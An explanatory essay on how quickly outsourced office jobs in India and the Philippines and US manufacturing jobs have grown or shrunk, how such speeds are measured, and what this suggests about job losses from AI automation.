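# How Fast Outsourced Jobs Have Disappeared, and What That Implies for AI

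## What counts as an outsourcing transition, and how is its speed measured?

Outsourcing means paying another company to do work that a firm's own staff could do. Offshoring means moving work to another country, either to a supplier or to the firm's own office there. Since the 1980s the two together have created large export industries, above all in India and the Philippines, where people answer telephones, process insurance claims and maintain software for companies abroad. AI systems can now do part of this work. Whether the jobs could disappear within years or only over decades depends partly on the technology. Outsourced employment has moved and shrunk before, and we can measure how fast it did so, but the same change can look fast or slow depending on what we count.

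### A bank and its call centre

Suppose a bank in Ohio, the client firm, pays a contractor in the Philippines, the host country, to answer its customers' calls. The contractor sells business process outsourcing (BPO), which covers office work such as customer service, claims handling, payroll and data entry. If the bank also pays an Indian company to write and maintain its mobile app, it is buying IT services, which include outsourced programming, software maintenance and computer operations. If the bank replaces the Philippine contractor with its own office and staff there, the work is still offshore but no longer outsourced. Such an office is called a captive centre, though the industry prefers "global capability centre". Work given to a contractor in Cleveland would be outsourced but not offshore.

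The *World Investment Report 2004* (2004) from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body, uses the same grid (home or abroad, in-house or bought in) and includes a bank that used both offshore options. Bank of America had outsourced software development to Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services in India, and in 2004 it announced a wholly owned back-office centre in Hyderabad, with at least 1,000 staff by mid-2005. If the bank had also moved the software work into its own centre, India might have lost no jobs even though the two suppliers would have lost a client.

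GAO's *International Trade* (2004), a study by the US Congress's audit office, found no commonly accepted definition of offshoring. Definitions differ on whether someone at home has to lose a job. A bank that adds 300 agents in Manila and keeps all its staff in Ohio has offshored work under some definitions and only expanded under others. The distinction makes little difference to the host country, since 300 people there depend on the bank either way.

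The Philippine industry employed 1.89 million people and earned $40.3 billion in 2025, according to *Industry Overview* (2026) by IBPAP, the country's trade association. India's technology industry employs about 5.95 million people, according to Outlook Business' *Indian Tech Industry Revenues to Grow 6.1% to $315 Bn in FY26*, which uses figures from the trade association Nasscom. The Indian total covers more than outsourcing. Nasscom's *India’s tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026) estimates revenue of $315 billion for the year to March 2026, of which $44 billion is hardware and software products. About $69 billion of the total comes from customers inside India.

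### Arrival, departure and mechanisation

Work can arrive in a host country, as when the Ohio bank closes a call centre at home and the Manila contractor starts hiring. It can leave for a rival country, as when the bank switches to a cheaper contractor in Colombia. Or it can be automated, as when a chatbot replaces the workers who handled calls about lost cards.

Different things limit the speed of these transitions. Jobs can arrive in a host country only as fast as it can recruit and train workers, and UNCTAD warned in 2004 that shortages of suitable workers could push up wages even in a country as large as India. Jobs leaving for Colombia face the same limit in the Colombian labour market. Mechanisation doesn't require recruiting a new workforce. It is slowed mostly by the changes needed inside the client firm, which has to connect the system to its records, trust it with customers and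 reorganise the work around it. The time office work took to move offshore is therefore weak evidence of how long a machine needs to replace it, but better evidence of how long client firms take to change an arrangement that works.

A falling total does not reveal which of these is happening. If Philippine employment dropped next year the cause might be chatbots, or Colombia, or Washington. The economist J.C. Punongbayan, in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), points out that US proposals to discourage offshoring could lead clients to postpone expansion in the Philippines before any new rule takes effect. (Work that returns to the client's own country is a departure like any other, with the home country as the rival.)

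Official statistics in the client's country have not helped much in identifying causes either. GAO reported that US employers attributed only 13,000 of the 1.5 million layoffs in a 2003 government survey, or 0.9%, to overseas relocation. But the survey covered only layoffs of at least 50 people within five weeks, at establishments with at least 50 staff. A bank could have moved its whole Ohio call centre to Manila without appearing in the survey, by hiring a replacement in Manila whenever someone left in Ohio. This approach relies on attrition, the share of staff who leave in a year, by choice or not.

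### What is shrinking, and since when

Suppose the Ohio bank uses 400 agents in Manila, and its contractor employs 20,000 people there for various clients. If the bank cancels, the contract loses all its jobs in a day. If the 400 agents worked in one building, that site closes too. The contractor's headcount falls by 2%, or by less if it moves some of the agents to another client. Employment in the Philippine industry falls by about 0.02%, too little to stand out in a year when other clients are hiring. Even a severe contraction of the industry looks mild in national employment figures. AMRO, which monitors the region's economies, put the industry at 3.8% of Philippine employment in 2024, so a fall of a fifth would remove less than 1% of the nation's jobs.

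Tasks can disappear before any of this happens. A chatbot may have taken over balance enquiries months before the cancellation without any agents leaving. For an agent who loses the job, the relevant measures are the time until the next job and what it pays, not the industry's rate of decline.

The automation of American telephone exchanges shows how much the measured speed of a transition can depend on the unit. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, traced what happened as AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, replaced operators who connected calls by hand with mechanical switches, one city at a time. After a city's conversion, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked there as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80%. The national change was far slower, and its measured extent depends on whether we count cities or the share of the network served. By 1940,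 mechanised exchanges served over half of the US network, but only 332 of the nearly 3,000 cities in the sample, about one in nine, had begun to convert. The two shares differ because conversions were much more common in big cities.

Young women who reached working age after a conversion found jobs at the usual rate, many as secretaries or in restaurants. But operators employed at the time of the conversion were less likely to be working at the next census, and those still working were more likely to have moved to lower-paying occupations.

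The measured speed depends as much on the starting date as on the unit. Mechanical switching was invented in the 1880s, but AT&T began its programme only in the late 1910s. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) puts the whole process at nearly a century. In a city that converted in 1925, however, the forty-year-old invention did not affect operators' work until the day it arrived.

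Energy researchers have also argued over when to start and stop timing a transition. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its first users to most of its potential users, usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. In *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016) object to a survey of rapid transitions that started timing after take-off and stopped at a quarter of the market, where older studies had stopped at half. Starting that late leaves out the formative phase, the years of testing and adaptation before sales take off, which averaged 22 years across 16 energy technologies. Market size also matters, because small markets can change quickly while large ones tend to change slowly. The 22-year average comes from technologies like nuclear plants and jet aircraft and probably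 does not apply to software, but the choice of start and end points matters there too.

The transition to generative AI could be timed from the underlying research, from the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022, or from the first year in which a host country's outsourcing headcount falls. Headcount in the Philippines has not yet fallen, and IBPAP forecasts another rise for 2026. Starting at the first fall in jobs is reasonable for measuring how long a decline lasts once it begins, but not for judging how much warning there will be.

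### Headcount, hiring, hours and revenue

Headcount is a stock, the number of people employed at a given date. Hiring is a flow into that stock, and flows can change much faster than stocks. Grubler and colleagues give the example of catalytic converters in American cars. Less than a year after the regulation, every new car had one, but converters took 10 years to reach 80% of the cars on the road and 20 years to reach 98%.

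If a call centre contractor stops hiring and 20% of its staff leave each year, hiring falls by 100% immediately, while headcount falls by 20% over the first year without any layoffs. A drop in hiring is therefore a useful early sign, but it is a poor measure of how many jobs have gone.

In India, the measures have already begun to diverge. Nasscom estimates that revenue grew 6.1% and headcount 2.3% in the year to March 2026, so revenue per worker rose by about 3.7%. The industry added 135,000 people net, slightly more than the year before, but according to Business Standard, Nasscom's president agreed that recruitment from university campuses had fallen. Net additions are hires minus all departures, including resignations, retirements and layoffs. They can hold up while campus recruitment falls if employers hire more people with experience or if fewer staff leave.

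Revenue is probably the least reliable measure of jobs. It changes with prices and exchange rates, and a supplier that automates a service but keeps its price the same earns as much with fewer workers. Revenue per worker also varies between kinds of employer. According to IBPAP, captive centres bring in about 22% of the Philippine industry's revenue but employ about 14% of its workers.

Hours are harder to observe. Punongbayan cites research in which AI assistance let customer-support staff resolve 15% more issues an hour. If the number of issues stays the same, the work then needs about 13% fewer hours (1 − 1/1.15). An employer can respond by cutting staff, shortening shifts, leaving longer gaps between calls or taking on work from new clients, and only the first reduces headcount. IBPAP labels its count "Headcount/FTE", but headcount and full-time equivalents (FTE) are different measures,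 since two half-time agents count as one FTE. If an employer shortens shifts instead of cutting staff, FTE falls while headcount stays the same.

A rising total can also hide losses. Punongbayan notes that firms can eliminate some positions while expanding others, and that hiring might have been stronger without automation. Headcount data doesn't include jobs that were never created.

### Two formulas

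Comparing an industry that shrank over thirty years with a call centre that shrank over three requires a common scale. If headcount falls from N0 to N1 over t years, the annual rate of decline is

d = 1 − (N1/N0)^(1/t)

The annual rate of decline, d, is the constant yearly percentage fall that would turn the starting headcount (N0) into the final one (N1). Suppose a Manila contractor goes from 1,000 agents to 600 in five years. N1/N0 is 0.6, the fifth root of 0.6 is about 0.903, and d is about 9.7%. Dividing the 40% loss by five would give 8%, which is too low because each year's percentage applies to a smaller workforce than the last.

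The half-life is the time in which headcount falls by half at a given annual rate of decline. Setting (1 − d)^h equal to one half and solving for h gives

half-life = ln 2 / −ln(1 − d)

At 5% a year, the half-life is 0.693/0.0513, or about 13.5 years. At 20% a year, it is 0.693/0.223, or about 3.1 years. The contractor in the example, at 9.7% a year, has a half-life of 6.8 years.

| Annual rate of decline | Half-life | Headcount left after ten years |
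|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34.3 years | 82% |
| 5% | 13.5 years | 60% |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 35% |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 11% |

The first formula also works for growth, with a negative d. Punongbayan makes the equivalent calculation for the Philippine industry's targets. Employment would have had to grow by about 9.6% a year to get from 1.9 million workers in 2025 to the original goal of 2.5 million in 2028. The revised best case of 2.14 million requires roughly 4% a year, close to the 3.7% reported for 2025. Based on these rates, the downgrade looks partly like a correction of an ambitious plan, and it does not by itself establish that AI has reduced employment.

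Both formulas assume that employment falls at a constant percentage rate, which it seldom does. Suppose the contractor loses a big client, drops from 1,000 agents to 800 in a year, and then holds steady for four more. Measured after the first year, the rate of decline is 20% a year and the half-life is 3.1 years, but measured after the fifth, they are 4.4% and 15.5 years. Both calculations are correct, but a forecast based on the first would have been badly wrong, because it would have predicted continued losses during the four years when employment held steady.

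A rate of job loss measured during a short slump can also reflect several causes. GAO found that US occupations and industries associated with offshoring had lost jobs faster than average since 2001, but it did not attribute the losses to offshoring because the dot-com bubble had burst in the same period. Extending that rate forward would have projected the effects of the bust along with those of offshoring. A single year in the Philippine series could similarly mislead about growth. Headcount rose by only about 1.5% in 2020, from 1.30 to 1.32 million. At that pace, the industry would have had about 1.4 million workers in 2025, nearly half a million fewer than it actually had.

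A rate measured over a few years is worth extrapolating only if there is reason to think its cause will continue. For example, a conversion programme may not yet have reached most of its cities, or clients may have already said they will not renew a batch of contracts. Extrapolation can also underestimate later declines. Most potential users have not yet adopted a technology near the start of its S-curve, so a decline of 1% a year then is a poor guide to the rate five years later.

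## How long did office work take to move offshore, and did forecasters see it coming?

Office work began moving offshore in large volumes in the late 1990s and was still moving in 2022. India and the Philippines each had several years of growth above 20% a year, then a longer period at roughly 4 to 7%. American forecasters correctly predicted that the work would move, but found it much harder to predict how many American jobs would go with it, and when.

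### The build-up in India and the Philippines

India's software and outsourced office sector employed about 285,000 people in the year to March 2000 and just over a million five years later, according to Nasscom estimates in MacroScan's *IT-Services as Locomotive*. Later Nasscom counts appear in two ministerial answers to India's parliament, *Employment Opportunities in I.T. Sector* (Ministry of Labour and Employment, 2009) and *Augmentation of IT Sector* (Ministry of Communications and Information Technology, 2014).

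The Philippine figures come from IBPAP, as published in its *Road Map 2016* and in Manila Bulletin's *ITBPM 2022 revenues hit $32.5 B; jobs reach 1.57 M* (2023). The worldwide figures cover all offshore locations and are midpoints of ranges estimated by Everest Group, a consultancy, and reported in IBPAP's *The Big PH IT-BPM Leap*. Indian years in the table end in March.

| Where | Start | End | Growth a year |
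|---|---|---|---|
| India | 285,000 (2000) | 1.0 million (2005) | 29% |
| India | 1.29 million (2006) | 2.24 million (2009) | 20% |
| India | 2.24 million (2009) | 3.13 million (2014) | 7% |
| Philippines | 236,000 (2006) | 918,000 (2013) | 21% |
| Philippines | 918,000 (2013) | 1.57 million (2022) | 6% |
| All offshore locations | 1.95 million (2005) | 3.75 million (2010) | 14% |
| All offshore locations | 3.75 million (2010) | 5.95 million (2015) | 10% |
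| All offshore locations | 5.95 million (2015) | 7.55 million (2020) | 5% |
| All offshore locations | 7.55 million (2020) | 9.25 million (2022) | 11% |

India's total for 2014 includes 680,000 people who served customers in India, which leaves 2.45 million working on exports. Everest estimated India's share of the offshore market at 38 to 40% in 2022. If that is a share of workers, India had 3.4 to 3.8 million offshore workers that year, and its export workforce had grown by 4 to 6% a year since 2014.

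The number of jobs added each year fell much less than the percentage growth rate. Worldwide, offshore employers added about 360,000 jobs a year between 2005 and 2010, 440,000 a year between 2010 and 2015, and 320,000 a year between 2015 and 2020. They then added about 850,000 a year until 2022, amid the pandemic, remote working and staff shortages in client countries. The workforce did not reach half its 2022 size until around 2012. The recession of 2008–09 slowed the expansion but did not stop it. Annual growth fell from 24% to 11% in India and from 24% to 14% in the Philippines, where it was back at 24% a year later.

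The employment totals are less reliable than the growth rates. A Philippine Statistics Authority report put BPO employment at 272,360 in June 2010, about half of IBPAP's 527,000 for that year. The official survey left out establishments with fewer than 20 workers, and it may have assigned some of the work that IBPAP counts as BPO to other industries. Early Indian totals, by contrast, are too broad. Of the 650,000 people Nasscom counted around the end of 2002, 260,000 worked in "user organizations", according to Tech Monitor's *Trade group warns of India IT worker shortage*. These were the computer staff of ordinary companies, and most of them had nothing to do with outsourcing. A constant percentage error doesn't affect the growth rate, but a change in who counts as an outsourcing worker does.

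The two countries also specialised. In 2013 about 586,000 of the Philippine workers, nearly two-thirds, did voice work. By then the Philippines had overtaken India as the largest call-centre employer, according to Rogelberg (2026), *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*.

### What had to be in place first

In 2004 an American programmer could earn three times as much an hour as an Indian one, according to GAO. Employers can take advantage of such a wage gap only if they can send work abroad and get it back, which became possible in the 1990s. Better switching equipment made international voice and data lines more reliable, developing countries built networks, and the price of carrying data fell. Common technical standards let computers in different companies and countries exchange files.

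Firms also had to explain each job to the workers taking it over. The studies that GAO reviewed agreed that firms could move work that consists mostly of information in a standard digital form, can be separated from their other work and documented step by step, and involves no meetings with customers. A claims department's work may meet these conditions in principle, but if only a few experienced clerks know the rules for handling an incomplete form, the firm has to write those rules down before a contractor in Manila can follow them.

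The contractor needs managers who can run a documented process without the client nearby. Indian software firms invested heavily in proving they had such managers. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute had developed a scale for rating how disciplined an organisation's software processes were. By July 2004, 74 organisations worldwide held the top rating, and 31 of them were headquartered in India.

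Clients took longer to trust offshore suppliers. They worried about power cuts, weak legal protection for their data and callers who disliked foreign accents, and the costs of network links, software licences and travel could make the savings disappointing. Many started with small projects. In 2004 the research firm Forrester found that only 5% of the thousand largest US companies used offshoring wherever they could. It expected most of the growth to come from firms that had tried small projects and would now commit more. Telephone lines were just as cheap for the other 95%, so technology was probably no longer the obstacle by then.

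### Forecasts made in the host countries

Some forecasts of the new industries' size were too low, and others were too high. In the early 2000s Nasscom expected India to need 1.1 million IT professionals by 2008 and feared it would find only 885,000. Nasscom later counted 2.01 million for 2008. Computerwoche's *Philippines IT commission warns of worker shortage* reported a Philippine official's forecast of growth from 163,000 workers to 1.083 million by 2010, about twice the number IBPAP eventually counted.

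Two other forecasts came close. *An Analysis of the Philippine Business Process Outsourcing Industry* (Magtibay-Ramos, Estrada and Felipe, 2007) predicted 500,000 to 600,000 workers for 2010, and the actual number was 527,000. In 2006, India's Ministry of Finance thought exports could reach $60 billion by 2010. They reached $49.7 billion in the year to March 2010 and $59 billion the following year. Both forecasts looked only three or four years ahead, in industries that were already growing fast.

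### Forrester's 3.3 million jobs

In November 2002 Forrester predicted that 3.3 million US service jobs would move abroad by 2015. Its analysts ranked 18 groups of occupations on four factors related to offshoring, then assigned each group a share of jobs that would have left by 2005, 2010 and 2015. The shares rose faster for groups with a higher rank, and Forrester applied them to the number of jobs in 2000. The weights were subjective, but Forrester gave precise figures, including 472,632 computer-related jobs in the total, as Vaas (2003) reported in *Offshore Outsourcing*.

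Eighteen months later, Forrester raised its estimate for the end of 2005 from 588,000 jobs to 830,000, after surveys of companies, meetings with suppliers and four trips to India. Its estimate for 2015 rose only slightly, to 3.4 million, and only because the official job counts used to calculate it had changed. The new evidence led Forrester to expect jobs to move sooner, but the 2015 estimate still depended on its judgement of what share of each occupation would eventually go.

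Nobody has counted the jobs that left, so the forecast can only be tested roughly. Everest estimated that 5.7 to 6.2 million offshore workers served clients worldwide in 2015, and North American clients made up 37 to 41% of the market in 2022. If the same share of workers served North America in 2015, they numbered between 2.1 and 2.5 million, well short of the 3.4 million Forrester forecast. The same calculation for 2022 gives 3.3 to 3.9 million. Forrester seems to have had the right order of magnitude but to have been several years early. Even this is generous, because many of those offshore workers took jobs that had never existed in the United States.

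Even if the forecast of 3.3 million jobs lost over 15 years had been exactly right, the losses would have been hard to see in the national figures. They would have averaged 220,000 a year, while in 2002, according to GAO, American employers eliminated about 8 million jobs every quarter and created nearly as many.

### Blinder's offshorable jobs

Princeton economist Alan Blinder asked which jobs could move offshore, whether or not anyone intended to move them. In a 2006 essay, he guessed that 42 to 56 million American jobs, or 30 to 40% of the total, were open to foreign competition, including 28 to 42 million in services. His 2007 paper, *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?*, replaced that guess with a ranking of 817 occupations.

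The ranking relied on official job descriptions and up to three questions about each occupation. The first was whether the worker has to be near a particular place in the United States, as a child-care worker does. If so, Blinder treated the job as impossible to move. If not, the second question was whether the worker has to be near colleagues. Jobs that don't require this, such as proofreading, are the easiest to send abroad. For the rest, the third question was whether the whole group has to stay in the country, as it does at an oil field but not at a factory. Within these categories, Blinder and a research assistant gave each occupation a score. Programmers and data-entry keyers got 100, telemarketers 95, bookkeepers 84 and sales managers 26. Depending on where Blinder drew the line, between 22% and 29% of US jobs counted as offshorable.

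The scores were also subjective, but separate checks gave similar results. A human-resources professional who rated the occupations separately agreed with Blinder in 587 of 799 cases on whether the work could move offshore at all. Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, surveyed households about their work and again arrived at roughly 25%. Lower estimates often had a narrower scope. The Berkeley economists Bardhan and Kroll got 11% by including only occupations where offshoring had already started or firms were planning it.

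A job "could move offshore" if someone abroad could do the work and deliver it electronically without much loss of quality, regardless of when or whether a firm moved it. Blinder's "a decade or two" was the time in which better communications would make the jobs movable, not the time in which firms would move them. Blinder declined to estimate how many would go, except to say that it would be a fraction. Some readers still took this as a prediction. *Apocalypse Soon?* (2006), a rebuttal from the Washington think tank ITIF, presented Blinder's thesis as the claim that one in three American jobs would probably go overseas.

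If 3.3 to 3.9 million offshore workers served North American clients in 2022, that was only about a tenth of the 28 to 42 million service jobs that Blinder had considered movable in 2006. Part of the explanation, according to the Congressional Research Service (2012), is that counts of offshorable jobs ignore the other factors employers consider when they choose a location. It also noted that some firms had brought work back because the service was poor or the wage gap had narrowed.

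Mankiw (2007), in *Blinder on Offshoring*, disputed the consequences of Blinder's account more than the account itself. He argued that if the shift took a generation, workers could retire from the shrinking occupations while new ones trained for the growing ones, and average unemployment over the next thirty years would be about the same as over the previous thirty. This argument depends entirely on speed, because retirement can absorb a decline of 2 or 3% a year but only a small part of a 20% decline.

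### What happened to the jobs at the top of the list

Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, matched Blinder's scores to census data on 414 occupations. Over about a decade, the jobs Blinder had rated easiest to move offshore grew neither faster nor slower than the rest, but working from home increased most in those occupations. Ozimek concluded that firms had used better communications to hire Americans who worked remotely. He did the study for Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers that benefits from enthusiasm about remote work, but the comparison of job growth uses public data.

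The government's employment projections for 2004 to 2014 were not correlated with the offshorability scores, and Blinder suspected that the projections were too optimistic about the most exposed occupations. Ozimek's evidence suggests that the projections for those occupations, taken together, were not too optimistic.

Equal growth doesn't rule out a good deal of offshoring. Demand for software rose throughout the period, and American programming jobs might have grown faster than average without Indian suppliers. Ozimek's comparison also starts in 2007, so it misses any American job losses caused by the fastest growth in Indian headcount, between 2000 and 2005.

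Liu and Trefler (2019), in *A Sorted Tale of Globalization*, found that service imports from China and India raised American white-collar workers' moves into unemployment by 0.9 percentage points, which they call large. The imports lowered the earnings of workers who stayed in their occupation by 2.3%, which they call tiny. Workers who switched to a lower-ranked occupation earned 13.9% less, and those who switched to a higher-ranked one earned 12.1% more. These last two estimates assume that workers who switched were otherwise like those who did not, and neither is statistically significant without that assumption.

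### Did calm totals hide a collapse in programming?

Critics of the reassuring studies reply that a national total, or an average over 414 occupations, can change little even when employment in one occupation collapses. They are right about the arithmetic, since Blinder's table lists 389,090 computer programmers in 2004, only about 0.3% of US jobs.

A collapse should also have appeared first in programming, since it had the highest possible score and Indian suppliers specialised in it. Employment in the industry that designs computer systems for other companies did fall quickly, by 5.7% a year from March 2001 to June 2004 according to GAO figures. That is a half-life of about 12 years. Total US employment fell by about 1% over the whole period. But the industry had grown by 11.1% a year in the 1990s boom, and by the second quarter of 2004 it was adding jobs again. Indian headcount was then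 still growing at close to 30% a year, so if offshoring had been the main cause of the American losses, they should have continued.

The Congressional Research Service (2005) estimated that offshoring accounted for no more than 10% of all the job losses that followed the 2001 recession. The share was higher for computer work. Global Insight, a consultancy working for an industry association, estimated that offshoring caused 104,000 of the 372,000 IT job losses between 2000 and 2003. Those 104,000 jobs were 28% of the losses, but only 2.8% of the core IT jobs that existed in 2000, or just under 1% a year.

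Programmers may have lost more than their share of the jobs. If all 104,000 had been theirs, and nothing else had reduced their number, the occupation would have shrunk from about 493,000 people to 389,000 in three years, a decline of 7.6% a year. So if Global Insight's estimate is sound, offshoring eliminated between almost none and 8% of programming jobs each year. Headcounts for the occupation cannot narrow that range much, because employers also change job titles. Blinder's table lists about 777,000 software engineers separately from programmers, so a programmer whose employer changes the title to software engineer drops out of the programmer count while keeping the same job.

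Some of the pressure from offshoring may have lowered pay instead. Blinder found that the 5.7 million people in the most offshorable occupations earned about 14% less in 2004 than similarly educated workers in the least offshorable of the occupations with a score. But the comparison covers only one year, and these occupations may have paid less before workers in India began competing for them.

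## Why did US factory jobs decline slowly for decades and then fall suddenly after 2000?

The loss of factory jobs is easy to see in US employment totals, unlike the effect of offshoring office work. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, manufacturing employment peaked at 19.6 million in June 1979 and was still 17.3 million in July 2000, but fell to 11.5 million by February 2010. The decline averaged 0.6% a year until July 2000, a half-life of about 120 years, and 4.2% a year after that, a half-life of 16 years. The usual explanations for the faster decline are a decision about tariffs on Chinese goods, two recessions and automation, but economists still disagree about how much each contributed.

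### A plateau between two steep falls

The long averages hide the shape of the decline, which is clearer in shorter periods.

| Period | Jobs at start | Jobs at end | Change a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1979 to December 1982 | 19.6 million | 16.7 million | −4.4% |
| December 1982 to July 2000 | 16.7 million | 17.3 million | +0.2% |
| July 2000 to January 2004 | 17.3 million | 14.3 million | −5.3% |
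| January 2004 to December 2007 | 14.3 million | 13.7 million | −1.0% |
| December 2007 to February 2010 | 13.7 million | 11.5 million | −8.1% |

Before 2000, US factory employment fell steeply, partly recovered and then levelled off, rather than declining slowly. The fall from 1979 to 1982 was about as fast as the average decline in the 2000s, but it stopped after three and a half years, and factories then rehired some workers. From 1984 to 2000, employment stayed between 16.7 and 18.1 million.

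During the plateau, many factory jobs also moved within the country. Fort, Pierce and Schott (2018), in *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, found that New England, the Mid-Atlantic states and the eastern Midwest lost 2.3 million factory jobs between 1977 and 2000, while the other regions together gained 0.8 million. The electronics company RCA, for example, kept moving its most labour-intensive work south and west for lower wages, and then to Mexico in the 1990s. A worker in Ohio could have lost a job to a cheaper location long before the national total fell. After 2000, factory employment fell in every region.

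### A tariff increase that never happened

The Smoot-Hawley Act of 1930 set high American tariffs, and in the 1990s those rates still applied by default to countries without market economies, including China. A 1974 law let the president exempt such a country for a year at a time, subject to approval by Congress, and presidents exempted China every year from 1980. The US therefore charged its ordinary low tariffs on Chinese goods, which averaged 4% in 1999. Without the exemption, the average would have been 37%.

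Renewal became contentious after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. The House of Representatives voted every year from 1990 to 2001 on whether to end the exemption. It voted to end it in 1990, 1991 and 1992, but the Senate did not sustain those votes. In October 2000, Congress made the low tariffs permanent, effective when China joined the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001. Importers kept paying the same tariffs but no longer had to worry about a sudden increase.

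Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, tested whether the end of this threat cost American jobs. For each industry, they calculated the gap between the high tariff that Chinese goods might have faced and the low one they did face. The average gap was 33 percentage points, but it varied widely. If the threat had been holding back imports and relocation, industries with large gaps should have lost more jobs after 2000 than industries with small ones, compared with their own earlier employment. In simplified form, the equation is

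ln(employment) = θ × (tariff gap, counted only from 2001) + controls + industry effect + year effect

The industry effect accounts for permanent differences between industries, such as toys and steel, and the year effect for anything that hit all industries equally. The coefficient θ then measures the extra change in employment that went with a larger gap once the threat had ended.

Using annual records of nearly every private workplace from 1990 to 2007, Pierce and Schott estimated θ at −0.47. The gap was 0.23 for an industry at the 25th percentile and 0.40 for one at the 75th. Multiplying the difference of 0.17 by −0.47 gives −0.08, so the industry with the larger gap lost about 8% of its employment relative to the other. Averaged over all of manufacturing, the estimate implies about 14% fewer jobs than if every industry had behaved like one with no gap.

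Industries with large gaps do not seem to have been declining faster than others already, since the gap had no statistically significant relationship with employment before 2001. Afterwards the relationship became steadily stronger. About four-fifths of the variation in the gaps came from tariffs set in 1930, which nobody could have chosen in anticipation of the job losses of the 2000s. The estimate shrank when Pierce and Schott controlled for other changes, such as the end of textile quotas and the bursting of the technology bubble, but it remained substantial. Further controls for the business cycle hardly changed it.

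Pierce and Schott also used the European Union as a comparison. It had given China permanent low tariffs in 1980, so nothing changed for European importers in 2000, although their industries faced the same Chinese competitors and could buy the same machines. If Chinese competitors or new machines had caused the American pattern, Europe should also have lost jobs in the industries that had large tariff gaps in the United States. In the same dataset, the estimated relationship between those gaps and job losses was large for the United States but almost exactly zero for Europe. European firms may be slower to cut staff, and the data end in 2005, so a delayed effect is possible.

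This method cannot measure what share of all the lost jobs the tariff decision caused, because the year effects remove any loss common to every industry. Autor, Dorn and Hanson, whom Pierce and Schott cite, estimated that Chinese imports as a whole caused between 26% and 55% of the decline from 2000 to 2007, depending on the assumptions.

### Why the end of a risk can release a backlog

Moving a factory costs money that the firm cannot get back. Suppose a toy maker could move production to China for $10 million and save $1.5 million a year, and that it wants a 10% annual return. If the savings are permanent, they are worth $15 million today, so the firm should move. If there is a 10% chance each year that Congress will permanently end the savings, they are worth only about $7 million, so the firm should stay.

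The move pays only if it saves more than about $2.2 million a year while the threat lasts, or $1 million once the threat is gone. Firms whose savings fall between those figures have a reason to stay put until the threat ends, and on that day they all gain a reason to move. Firms also have a reason to wait if Congress seems likely to settle the matter soon, since waiting a year loses that year's savings but avoids getting stuck with a factory in the wrong country.

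Companies described their position in much the same way. A Mattel representative told Congress that the risk of losing the low tariffs might be small, but that losing them would be catastrophic because toys would face a 70% tariff. A congressional commission later counted more than eighty corporations that announced plans to shift production to China between October 2000 and April 2001. Announcements rose from two a month at the start to nineteen in April. A recession began in March, so the tariff decision may not explain the whole increase, but announcements were already rising before then.

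Even so, the backlog took years to clear, and the estimated effect on employment was still growing in 2007. Suppliers of the most exposed industries also cut jobs, because their customers bought less or because the suppliers followed those customers to China. In an earlier version of the study, Pierce and Schott found that about a quarter of the effect came from employers creating fewer jobs and the rest from extra job losses. Attrition alone therefore could not have accounted for most of the decline.

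### Most of the losses came in recessions

The tariff decision doesn't explain why factory employment fell so fast in 2001 and 2008 but so slowly in between. Chinese exports to the United States more than tripled between 2000 and 2007, yet employment fell by only 1% a year from 2004 to 2007.

Manufacturing lost 8.1 million jobs between June 1979 and February 2010. Monthly figures show that 6.8 million of that loss came during the five official recessions, which covered only 15% of those months. Including the first year after each recession raises the loss only slightly, to 6.9 million, because factories rehired after the recessions of the early 1980s, and those gains nearly offset the jobs lost in the year after the later recessions. Some of the jobs lost in recessions therefore came back, so the 6.8 million figure somewhat overstates the permanent loss.

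Manufacturing lost 2.1 million jobs during the economic expansion from November 2001 to December 2007, about 1.5 million of them in the first 26 months. In earlier decades, factories would have been hiring by then. The Economic Policy Institute's *Manufacturing employment in recessions and recoveries* compares manufacturing employment with its peak before each downturn. In the early 1980s, employment fell to 89% of its peak but was back to 96% three years after the peak. Three years after the 2001 peak, it was at 84%, and after six years it was at 82%.

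The pattern extends well beyond factories. *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (Jaimovich and Siu, 2012, revised 2018) examines routine occupations, in which workers follow well-defined procedures. These include machine operators, but also secretaries, bank tellers and data-entry keyers, whose work resembles much of what firms later outsourced. Routine employment per adult fell by about 25% between 1990 and 2017, and 88% of the fall (measured in logarithms) happened during recessions or within six months of one, though these times made up only about a fifth of the period. Manufacturing accounted for 37% of the loss.

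The number of routine jobs per adult fell in steps, but the adult population grew by roughly a third over those years, so the total number of routine jobs ended up close to where it had started. That total did not collapse as the number of manufacturing jobs did.

Jaimovich and Siu also looked at the recessions of 1970, 1975 and 1982. Routine jobs disappeared in those too, but they began to return within seven months of the end of each recession, which did not happen after the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2009. Weak demand alone would explain the losses but not the failure to recover, so something else must have reduced the need for these workers. The evidence from other countries is mixed. Jaimovich and Siu found weaker employment recoveries in western Europe after 1990, but they cite a study by Graetz and Michaels that found routine-heavy industries outside the United States recovered no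 more slowly than others. So it is uncertain whether employers in India or the Philippines would behave like American ones.

### Why managers wait for a slump

In *Technology Moves Gradually. Job Losses Often Don't* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Labor Matters, Gad Levanon argues that the technology was usually available before the recession, but managers became more willing to use it once the recession began. While revenue is growing, a firm has good reasons to keep workers it could do without. Layoffs hurt morale and reputation, people who leave take their knowledge with them, and nobody wants to be the first to announce mass cuts in a boom. In a recession, managers have to save money and everyone else is cutting too, so they can carry out plans they already had.

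This is Levanon's interpretation of the employment figures, and the essay gives no direct evidence of what managers were thinking. The essay is also wrong that job losses continued for a year or two into each recovery. Manufacturing gained 1.3 million jobs in the two years after the 1982 recession, though the argument fits 2001 much better.

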